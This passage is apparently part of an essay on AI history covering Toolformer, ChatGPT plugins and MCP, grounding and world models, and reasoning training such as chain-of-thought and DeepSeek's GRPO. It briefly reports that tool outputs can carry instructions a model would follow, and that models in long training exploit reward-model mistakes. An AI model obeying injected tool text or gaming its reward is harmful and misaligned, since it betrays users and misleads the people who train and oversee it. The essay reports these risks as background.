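- L⁻ is the smaller of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result.

They kept the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold chosen for each tool.

One of the paper's examples is a sentence saying that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. The call, placed just before "29%", divides 400 by 1,400 and returns 0.29. Suppose the loss is 3.0 with no call, 2.8 with the call alone and 0.9 with the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of the first two, 2.8, so the improvement is 1.9 and the call is kept at a threshold of 1. Measuring the loss for the call without its result matters because the wording of a question can itself hint at the answer.

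The rule rewards search results that improve prediction, even when they aren't useful. On a web page advertising a "fast train to success", a search returned the history of a song called "Fast Train", yet the loss fell by 0.92. Useful calculations were rare in web text. At a threshold of 1, the method produced about 61,000 examples of searches but fewer than 1,000 of calculations.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The version with calls blocked had the same training as Toolformer, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the tools.

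| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls blocked | Toolformer | GPT-3, about 25 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing statements of fact (T-REx) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| Facts that change over time (TempLAMA) | 13.7 | 12.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
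| Questions in German about English texts (MLQA) | 16.5 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 1.1 |

Tools helped most when a single call could supply the answer. Trivia questions required searching, and Toolformer could not rephrase a failed query or look at a second result. For facts that change over time, the best approach would have been to get the date from the calendar and then ask who held a position on that date. Schick and colleagues allowed only one call per question, and the training text contained no examples of chained calls because they had generated each call separately.

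Toolformer also needed help deciding when to call a tool. Schick and colleagues let it start a call whenever the marker for a call was among the ten most likely next tokens. When the marker had to be the most likely token, Toolformer made calls for only 8.5% of the questions in the WebQuestions dataset, though the search engine could have helped with many of them. Its score fell from 26.3% to 19.3%, close to the 18.9% it scored without tools. Most of the tools also brought no benefit in models with fewer than about 775 million parameters.

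### Plugins, function calling and the Model Context Protocol

The first ChatGPT plugins came from companies such as Expedia, OpenTable and Wolfram. Each company wrote a description of what its service could do, and when a user switched on a plugin, ChatGPT added its description to the model's prompt. OpenAI itself supplied a web browser and a code interpreter that ran programs the model wrote.

Evidence of how much people used plugins is mostly indirect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly said in 2023 that usage suggested plugins other than browsing did not yet have product-market fit (PMF), meaning strong demand. *What I learned from making a top ChatGPT plugin*, by the project-management software company Dart, reports that he later more or less retracted the remark. Dart got a steady but slowly declining flow of sign-ups from its own plugin, and those customers were less likely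 to stay than others. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* that he used browsing and the code interpreter daily but had found no outside plugin worth keeping up with.

Gizmodo reported that OpenAI removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen on 6 November 2023. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's forum, users could not start new plugin conversations from 19 March 2024 and could continue existing ones only until 9 April. ChatGPT's weekly users still doubled between November 2023 and August 2024, so its growth evidently did not depend on plugins.

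Function calling, released in June 2023, offered the same ability to developers building their own products. OpenAI had trained new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to recognise when a function was needed and to format the call correctly. Willison, in *Function calling and other API updates*, described it as effectively an implementation of ReAct. On the same day, OpenAI cut the price of text sent to GPT-3.5 by 25% and introduced a version that could read four times as much, so any later rise in use would be hard to attribute to function calling. OpenAI also warned that text returned by a tool could contain instructions that the model would follow, and advised developers to ask users for confirmation before a model sent an email or bought anything.

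The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, reduced the work of connecting AI applications to tools. If ten applications each need their own connector for 50 tools, developers have to write 500 connectors. With a common standard, each application and each tool needs to support the standard only once, which takes 60 implementations. MCP gives a model access to many more tools but doesn't improve its ability to choose among them.

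OpenAI adopted MCP in 2025, according to Drag's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, and later brought back the name "plugins". In July 2026 it merged ChatGPT's apps with the plugins for Codex, by then its coding product, according to Alpic's *In ChatGPT/Codex merge, OpenAI combines Apps and plugins, all based on MCP*. In September it added plugins for the customer-support service Zendesk and the note-taking program OneNote, according to the Hungarian edition of its release notes, *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések*.

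### Unready models or a badly designed product?

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has since said of plugins that "It didn't work at all because the models weren't ready" (The Decoder, *OpenAI cofounder envisions "almost no interface" future where nobody learns software anymore*). Brockman has a commercial interest in this explanation because OpenAI sells newer models, but others offered it at the time. In June 2023 the blogger Rickard, in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, suggested that GPT-4 picked the wrong plugins or failed to chain several calls reliably. He thought this was the main problem with most agent software.

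GAIA, a benchmark published in November 2023, contains questions that are simple for people but take several steps, such as finding a web page, reading a file and doing a calculation. People answered 92% correctly and GPT-4 with plugins 15%. The testers had chosen the plugins for each question, so difficulty finding the right ones in the plugin store cannot explain the gap. In February 2025, OpenAI reported a score of about 67% for deep research, an agent that combined browsing with a newer reasoning model. Both the model and its harness had changed, so the improvement cannot be credited to the model alone.

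The product also had many faults. *Why are ChatGPT plugins so hard to discover and use?* attributes low use to a $20 subscription, a hidden menu for switching plugins on, and the need to install each one separately with almost no information about it. Users could run only three at a time, according to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*. Demand may have been low too. Rickard thought a few clicks on a website were often easier than typing a request into a chat, and Altman reportedly suspected that companies wanted ChatGPT inside their apps rather than their apps inside ChatGPT.

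OpenAI's own tools are a useful comparison because they were available in the same product at the same time. Willison used browsing and the code interpreter daily, which shows that the 2023 models could handle some tools well enough to be useful. Analytics India Magazine's *Did OpenAI Just Kill Plugins?* adds that built-in browsing made many outside plugins redundant. OpenAI switched browsing off for a time in 2023 for a reason unrelated to the model's ability. TechRadar's *ChatGPT pulls plug on Bing integration* reported that people were using it to read articles behind paywalls.

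GPTs, which replaced plugins, provide a rough test of the design explanation because they fixed several of the plugins' faults while the models stayed much the same. OpenAI introduced these custom versions of ChatGPT in November 2023. They came with their tools already set up, and anyone could make one without writing code. Techopedia counted more than 3 million GPTs, against slightly over 1,000 plugins. Yet according to *OpenAI’s Nick Turley on transforming ChatGPT into an operating system*, an article from October 2025, neither plugins nor the GPT Store "exactly" took off. Easier setup was evidently not enough, although GPTs may have had a drawback of their own. A user on OpenAI's developer forum who combined several plugins every day asked whether GPTs would be unable to do the same.

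Unreliable models seem to be the better explanation for tasks that needed several calls, and poor design or weak demand for tasks that needed only one. A reliable model would have made little difference to someone who preferred to book a table on a restaurant's website. Using a 2026 model with the 2023 menus would be a cleaner test. The revived plugins don't isolate the effect of better models, because OpenAI also changed the interface and the connecting standard.

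Tool use therefore became routine at different times for different tasks. Single searches and short programs were part of some people's daily work by mid-2023, about 18 months after WebGPT. Long chains of calls took longer to become dependable, and in business they often still need help. The Decoder reports that models still require a lot of prompt work and custom connections, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each set up a separate company to send staff to customers' offices to do this work.

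## Grounding and world models, 2020 to 2026

An old objection is that text can never be enough without grounding, the connection between words and the things they stand for. A weather tool can give a model the current temperature in Boston, 54 degrees, but only as more text. A newer objection is that AI lacks a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change. Both are claims about mechanism, and people disagree about what would count as supplying grounding or a world model.

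### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad's 1990 paper asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads to more symbols, which lead to others, and he compared the search to a merry-go-round. The argument runs as follows:

1. A symbolic program handles its symbols by rules that depend only on their shape.
2. Definitions that link symbols to other symbols are no help to someone who understands none of them.
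3. Some symbols must therefore get their meaning from a connection to the world outside the system.
4. A purely symbolic program has no such connection, so whatever its symbols mean, they mean only to the people who read them.

Harnad also proposed a remedy, described in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023). A system first forms analogue copies of what its senses receive, which let it tell inputs apart. It then reduces these copies to the features that identify a category, such as horses or stripes, and names the categories. It can build other meanings by combining names, so someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from a description.

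*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was attacking only symbolic AI. He expected neural networks to provide the link to the senses, and a network that recognises horses in photographs does roughly what he wanted the bottom layer to do. A language model trained only on text is an awkward case because it is a neural network whose only input is symbols.

Some roboticists reject the symbol grounding problem or think they have solved it. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls it ill-posed, because it arises only for someone who starts with ready-made symbols and then looks for their meanings. The survey also cites a paper by Luc Steels whose title says the problem has been solved.

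### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, aimed a similar argument at language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies without seeing what the messages are about. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, a compliment is enough to keep up the pretense. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

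The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.
2. A language model trains only on form, which is to say on strings of text.
3. Strings by themselves do not contain that relation.

It follows that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

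The main objection is to the third premise. Text is evidence about the world that produced it, and the best way to predict text may be to model that world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network trained to predict words learns more and more about people and their circumstances (recounted in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review). Today's chatbots can give advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could answer that the web is full of advice about bears, whereas the islanders had never discussed them. That is fair, but it makes the argument much less useful as a forecast, because the octopus will rarely fail if the text already covers nearly everything people need help with.

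Others dispute the first premise. *The Vector Grounding Problem* distinguishes several things that people call grounding and argues that neither pictures nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a system's states to refer to things in the world. In a 2022 survey described in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

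Harnad did not change his mind. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), which includes his conversations with ChatGPT, he held that ChatGPT lacks grounding and tried to explain why it does so well anyway. He suggested that language at a very large scale has regularities of its own that make up for some of the missing grounding.

### What vision added to GPT-4

Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning from text paired with other data, such as pictures. Their second premise therefore stopped applying to the leading models once developers also trained them on images. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives exam results with and without image input.

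| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, no images | GPT-4 with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 | 298 |
| LSAT, for law schools (120–180) | 149 | 161 | 163 |
| SAT mathematics (200–800) | 590 | 690 | 700 |
| GRE quantitative (130–170) | 147 | 157 | 163 |
| GRE verbal (130–170) | 154 | 165 | 169 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round (out of 60) | 24 | 38 | 36 |

Images added little to GPT-4's scores, even though some of the questions contain figures. The largest gain was on the GRE's quantitative section, where graphs are common, but the score on the verbal section, which has no pictures, also rose by four points, so part of the difference must have another cause. GPT-4 without images had already made most of the improvement over GPT-3.5. If lack of grounding had been limiting performance on text questions, one would expect a bigger change. But the table can't show whether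 training on pictures improves a model's grasp of words, because that would require comparing two models trained identically except for the pictures.

Vision let models take on new kinds of task. Users could photograph a broken bicycle and ask how to fix it, or have the model read a chart, and blind people could have it describe their surroundings. ChatGPT's paying users got image input in autumn 2023, and the service's user totals did not jump afterwards. Vision also let models read a computer screen, although that took longer to become useful.

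### A board inside the network

Grounding links a system's words to things, and a world model is supposed to capture how those things behave. The idea of a world model goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it before taking them. In current AI, the term can mean either structure that forms inside a network trained for something else or a separate system built to make predictions.

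The standard example of internal structure is Othello-GPT. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT on 20 million random games of Othello, written as lists of moves. They gave it no board or rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. They trained another version without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. It still almost never made an illegal move in those games, which rules out simple memorising.

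The researchers then tested whether the network represented the board internally. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to label each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. It mislabeled about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they probed an untrained network. A probe might find information that the network never uses, so they also altered the activity until the probe's output matched a different position. The network then predicted moves that were legal in that position.

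This shows that predicting sequences can produce an internal model of the process that generates them, but it is less clear how good that model is. Quanta Magazine describes later work that found scattered rules of thumb rather than one coherent model of the board. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* discusses one such rule, which treats square B4 as empty if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list of moves. The rule fails whenever someone plays B4 after A4. The essay also objects that Othello is a symbolic game that people can play with pen and paper, unlike physical tasks such as washing dishes.

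### Taxis in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues moved closer to the physical world by training networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The networks almost always predicted legal turns, but a network can do that without a coherent map, because most corners allow several turns. Vafa and colleagues therefore also checked whether the networks allowed the same continuations after two routes that ended at the same corner, and different continuations after routes that ended at different corners. The networks often failed, and the street map that the researchers reconstructed from their routes contained streets that do not exist.

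They also introduced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with other legal ones. A network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of trips when there were no detours, 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced at random, and 8% when the chance was 10%. A network trained on random wandering handled detours much better. When each turn had a 75% chance of being replaced, it completed 74% of trips if the replacements were random, and 51% if they were the legal turns to which it gave the lowest probability.

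Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a map inside the random-walk network, although critics often cite the earlier study as proof that such networks have no real map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they set that activity to represent a chosen intersection and gave the network a move, the representation of the correct next intersection became more active than any other for 76.6% of streets. When they changed the network's represented position to an intersection beside the destination, its next move was toward the destination, so the network uses the map. It also represents the direction of the goal. When the researchers removed that representation, the network kept making legal turns but could seldom reach distant destinations.

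On their account, the network makes errors because it loses track of the taxi's location. It represents 4,516 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their representations overlap. On long, unusual rides, the signal for the current intersection weakens, another intersection's representation takes over, and the network makes a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference prevented many of these errors. Detours cause errors mainly because they produce kinds of rides that were very rare in training.

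This seems convincing for the network they studied in detail, though that network was also the most robust one in the original tests. Vafa and colleagues' practical warning still holds, because a passenger would get lost in either case. But the diagnosis changes from a missing map to unreliable use of a map, much as models in the car-wash tests often had the relevant fact but failed to apply it.

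A model can also predict accurately without learning a general law. *World models and AI* describes another study led by Vafa, in which a network was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network predicted the planets' paths very well, but the forces implied by its predictions looked nothing like Newton's and differed from one solar system to the next.

### LeCun's separate predictor

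Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, wants engineers to build world models deliberately. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* divides an agent into modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the states they would lead to, and a cost module scores those states. The actor revises its proposal until the predicted cost is low. The agent then takes the first action and observes the world again. A short-term memory stores states, and a configurator adjusts the other modules for the task.

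The hard part is what to predict. Someone who knocks a glass off a table expects it to break without imagining where each shard will land. A system that has to predict every pixel of a video spends much of its effort on such details. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compressed description of the missing part. In outline, training minimises

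loss = ‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖

Here x is the visible part of a video and y the hidden part. The encoder E turns x into a list of numbers, the predictor P predicts the list for y, and a second encoder, Ē, produces the target. If both encoders gave the same numbers for every video, the loss would be zero but the system would have learned nothing. V-JEPA, Meta's version for video, avoids this by making Ē a slowly updated copy of E that the loss does not adjust directly.

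For V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, Meta trained an encoder on over a million hours of internet video. It then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, so that it could predict the effect of a movement. To plan, the system looks for movements a₁ … a_T that minimise

‖P(E(now), a₁ … a_T) − E(goal)‖

where the goal is a photograph of the desired result. Robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts, with photographs of the intermediate stages to guide them. That is a real first demonstration, on simple tasks. According to 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese digest of an English article on world models, it was still the fullest public demonstration of JEPA in August 2026. It had not shown that the compressed descriptions contain enough to plan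 in an open environment. Randall Balestriero, who has worked on JEPA with LeCun, calls this the biggest unknown.

### Genie and Dreamer

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, takes the approach that LeCun criticises. It generates a scene from a text prompt, such as a snowy mountain at dusk, and produces each new image from the earlier ones and the user's movements. A user can walk around for a few minutes and make it rain. In January 2026 Google released Project Genie, an experimental product based on this work. Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* explains the hope behind such models. A robot shopkeeper would need a huge amount of practice, which a simulated shop could supply much more cheaply than a real one. But a video model represents only what it shows. If it generates one aisle, the next aisle doesn't exist, so a broken freezer there can't spoil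 the fish.

Genie simulates environments but does not choose actions. DeepMind's Dreamer 4 (September 2025) is an agent with a built-in simulator. It learned how the video game Minecraft works from recordings of people playing, then practised in its own simulation instead of in the game. It was able to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in a randomly generated landscape, but only rarely.

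| System | What it predicts | Main demonstration | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, June 2025 | Compressed descriptions of video | Simple handling of objects by robot arms | Longer tasks in open environments |
| Genie 3, August 2025, and Project Genie, January 2026 | The next image | Worlds that a user can explore | Things out of view; no goals of its own |
| Dreamer 4, September 2025 | Compressed descriptions that it can turn into images | Mining diamonds after imagined practice | One game |

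Danijar Hafner, who led the Dreamer 4 project, disputes LeCun's contrast between the two approaches because Dreamer 4 learns from pixels but predicts in compressed form. He believes the framework for household robots now exists and that only data, computing power and deployment are still needed.

### Which world models have arrived?

Explicit world models are as old as AI. Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, points out that Alan Turing's chess program of the late 1940s updated a model of the board after every move. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar point in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. Learned predictors also predate the current excitement about world models. *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* credits David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with agents that trained entirely inside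 a learned simulation, and says that DreamerV3, an ancestor of Dreamer 4, mastered over 150 tasks with the same settings.

Learned world models have arrived for games. Interactive simulators are generally available, and robots that plan with a learned model have had a first demonstration. World models inside trained networks arrived in 2022 for small closed worlds, if one accepts probes and interventions as the test, though nobody had said beforehand what result would count as passing. These internal models cannot explain any later jump in usefulness, because whatever models of the world ChatGPT contained were already there when people began paying for it.

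蒋 reports that current prototypes of the separate predictors still have very limited applications. At the World Robot Conference in August 2026, Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, named poor generalisation as the main bottleneck for robots, according to 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026). Use in driving is further along. In February 2026, Waymo, Google's sister company, described a simulator based on Genie 3 in which its software can rehearse rare events, such as meeting an elephant on the road. But Waymo was selling driverless rides years earlier, so the simulator improves a service that already worked.

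De Witte, whose own company builds world models, reports in *World Models* that LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, raised $1.03 billion and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raised $1 billion. This funding reflects investors' hopes, since neither company had to build a useful robot to raise it.

### A name for whatever AI lacks

According to 蒋, Mitchell complains that "world model" has become a label for every shortcoming of existing AI. Researchers don't agree on what such a model should represent, or know whether an internal model of physical reality would give a machine a child's flexible intelligence. She worries that the industry will use the term for everything that separates present systems from AGI. The headline of Fortune's *Goldman tackles AI’s missing link* (2026) shows how easily this happens. Mitchell used the idea in a similar way herself in *AI’s challenge of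 understanding the world* (2023), which named rich internal models of the world as something AI lacked. She still expects world models to bring real improvements, but thinks AGI needs much else, including the ability to recognize how uncertain its own predictions are.

Her complaint bears on the claim that a world model is the last missing piece of AGI. If the term covers whatever is still lacking, that claim is true by definition, and no system short of AGI can have a world model. LeCun's own definition avoids this problem because researchers can test whether a system meets it. In AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026), he describes a world model as something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions.

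LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to build such systems. He thinks a world model is one essential part of an intelligent system, and that larger language models will not reach human-level AI. One of his arguments is that a four-year-old has taken in roughly as much data by sight as there is in the text used to train a large language model. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry some 2 million bytes a second, that comes to 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million, or about 10¹⁴ bytes. A person would need many thousands of years to read that much text. The comparison shows that text is a narrow source, but it does not show that text lacks anything essential. Blind children receive far less data and still learn how the world works. LeCun replies that they learn by touch.

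Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives the obvious reply that larger models keep improving and there is little hard evidence that they will stop. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said he was sure large foundation models would be a key component of AGI, though he is also looking for further breakthroughs. LeCun's strongest claims are also about systems trained only on language, while the leading models now learn from images and the results of their own actions too.

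*General agents need world models* proves that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's choices. LeCun is therefore right that a general agent needs a world model. But the proof does not require the model to be a separate module, so a language model that becomes a good enough agent will have acquired one. Researchers still dispute whether training on text, images and tasks can produce such an agent at a reasonable cost, or whether JEPA would do it with far less data.

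LeCun does not expect his missing ingredient to produce a sudden jump. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that human-level AI would come through gradual progress, not as an event.

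## Step-by-step reasoning, 2019 to 2026

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, thought deep learning lacked deliberate reasoning. He used a distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). System 1 is fast and automatic, and is enough to answer 2 + 2. System 2 is slow and deliberate. Most people need it for 17 × 24. They work out 17 × 20 = 340, remember it, work out 17 × 4 = 68, and add the two to get 408.

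At the NeurIPS conference in December 2019, Bengio's (2019) *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* labelled System 1 "Current DL" and System 2 "Future DL". Three days later, his *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning* listed the step from System 1 to System 2 among the things deep learning still needed to reach human-level AI.

Bengio claimed that deep learning lacked step-by-step reasoning in 2019, but the remedy he proposed was fairly modest. He wanted to extend deep learning, not replace it, though he doubted that larger datasets, larger models and faster computers would be enough. He expected new designs to grow out of two existing tools: attention, which lets a network weigh the parts of its input differently, and deep reinforcement learning. Language models already relied on attention, and reinforcement learning later produced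 the reasoning models.

### Writing out the working

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each word fragment it produces. If it answers a long problem immediately, it must fit all the steps into very little calculation. Writing out the steps gives it more calculation, and it can use each intermediate result to produce the next.

In 2021, researchers trained models to use written "scratchpads". In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a large model could do something similar without being trained to. Their method, chain-of-thought prompting, puts a few solved problems in the prompt and shows the steps for each. In one of them, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, so he has 5 + 6 = 11.

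The model then gets a new problem, which is to find how many apples a cafeteria has after starting with 23, using 20 for lunch and buying 6 more. Its answer was 27 when the solved examples gave only answers. When they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of Google's largest PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. Models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters gained little or got worse, because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Google researchers then had PaLM write many chains of reasoning for each problem and took the most common answer, which raised the score to about 74%.

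In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that solved examples weren't necessary. They tested different phrases placed before an InstructGPT model's answers on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems.

| Added phrase | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "Let's think." | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

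A five-word phrase can't teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have had the skill. Adding the phrase more than quadrupled a score, which makes it about the closest thing to a missing ingredient in the record. OpenAI was already selling access to the model, and any customer could type the phrase, but there was no rush of customers until a free chat interface arrived six months later.

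### o1 and longer thinking

Prompting brings out the reasoning steps a model already tends to write. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write better ones. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed. ARC Prize, which runs a contest in learning new rules, described o1 as the "let's think step by step" idea applied in training as well as in use.

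The models in the table below had one attempt at each exam question and up to 10 submissions in the programming contests. AIME is a competition for strong American school students, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Programming contests (Elo rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA, physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
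| GPQA, chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| GPQA, biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The gains were large in mathematics and physics, where answers follow from long calculations, but modest in biology, probably because recalling the right fact matters more there.

OpenAI also plotted o1's AIME accuracy against the computing used for each answer, on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose smoothly, with no sudden jump. A second chart showed the same rise with more training. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer*, a LessWrong post, cautioned that the two charts' computing axes probably cover very different dollar amounts, since a company can spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run but not on a single question.

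Making more attempts improved scores, as did making longer ones. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems. It solved 83% by majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring function picked the best of 1,000. Going from 74% to 93% therefore took about a thousand times as much computing, which few customers would pay for.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI didn't publish its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in January 2025, along with the weights of its reasoning model, R1. The method is clearest in R1-Zero, an experimental version. DeepSeek started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, a network trained only to continue text, and gave it no human examples of reasoning.

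OpenAI had trained a reward model on people's rankings for InstructGPT, but DeepSeek used problems that a program could check. A mathematical answer earned a reward if it matched the known solution, and code earned one if it passed its tests. The model was also rewarded for putting its thinking and its answer in the right places. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model for the reasoning tasks because, over long training, the model being trained tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

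The training method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For a question q, the current model writes a group of G answers, o₁ … o_G, and a checker gives each a reward r_i. An answer's *advantage* is how much better it did than the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)

Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two right ones score 1 while the other six score 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the two right answers, including their working, and lowers the probability of the other six.

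To control the size of the change, GRPO uses the ratio between an answer's probability under the model in training and under the model that wrote it:

ρ_i = π_θ(o_i|q) / π_old(o_i|q)

Training then maximises the average of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a right answer brings no further gain once it has become 20% more probable, so one lucky group cannot distort the model much. The last term penalises drifting from a reference model, as in InstructGPT. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, uses the same clipping but needs a separate network to estimate the advantage. GRPO compares each answer with its group instead, which takes less computation.

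R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands without any reward for length. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore started R1's training with some written examples and added further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8%, about the same as o1.

The formula also means that a model can learn only from problems it already solves some of the time. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

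### New ability or better aim?

That limit suggests that such training may only make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

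In a toy example, a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, A and B. Training raises its chance on A to 90% but lowers its chance on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They took base models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and compared them with versions that others had trained on checkable mathematics problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew to tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Another trained model started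 almost 30 points ahead of its base on AIME but lost that lead as the attempts increased.

They reported similar results for programming and for questions about images, where the starting models had already been instruction-tuned. The base models also gave the trained models' solutions a reasonable probability. Six training algorithms, including GRPO, performed about equally well. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written reasoning, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

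A model given 128 attempts may guess some answers correctly. To check, Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K. The base and trained models had each solved 25 of them. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24, and the trained model for 23. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, since code has to pass all its tests.

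Wen and colleagues (2025) soon replied with a stricter measure, which counted a mathematical attempt only if the answer was correct and a language model judged the working sound. On recent AIME problems, the trained model they studied stayed ahead of its base model by this measure, however many attempts each had. In another early reply, *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model on more varied tasks and for much longer than usual, at more than 2,000 steps. It solved some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were smallest where the starting model was already strong, often in mathematics, so the two groups' findings conflict less than their papers' titles suggest.

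Others accepted the diagnosis and changed the training. One proposal gives extra reward for correct answers to which the model had assigned a low probability. *RL for reasoning by adaptively revealing rationales* (2025) shows the model part of a worked solution and gradually takes it away, so that the model begins to have some success on problems it could never solve from scratch. A curriculum, which orders problems by difficulty, should help for the same reason. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is a direct reply to Yue and colleagues.

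It seems likely that the short training runs of early 2025 mostly sharpened existing ability, and that longer or better-designed runs can add some new ability. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the test on o1, because the company has not released o1's base model. Yue and colleagues blamed current methods and called for larger training runs and practice in environments that respond to the model.

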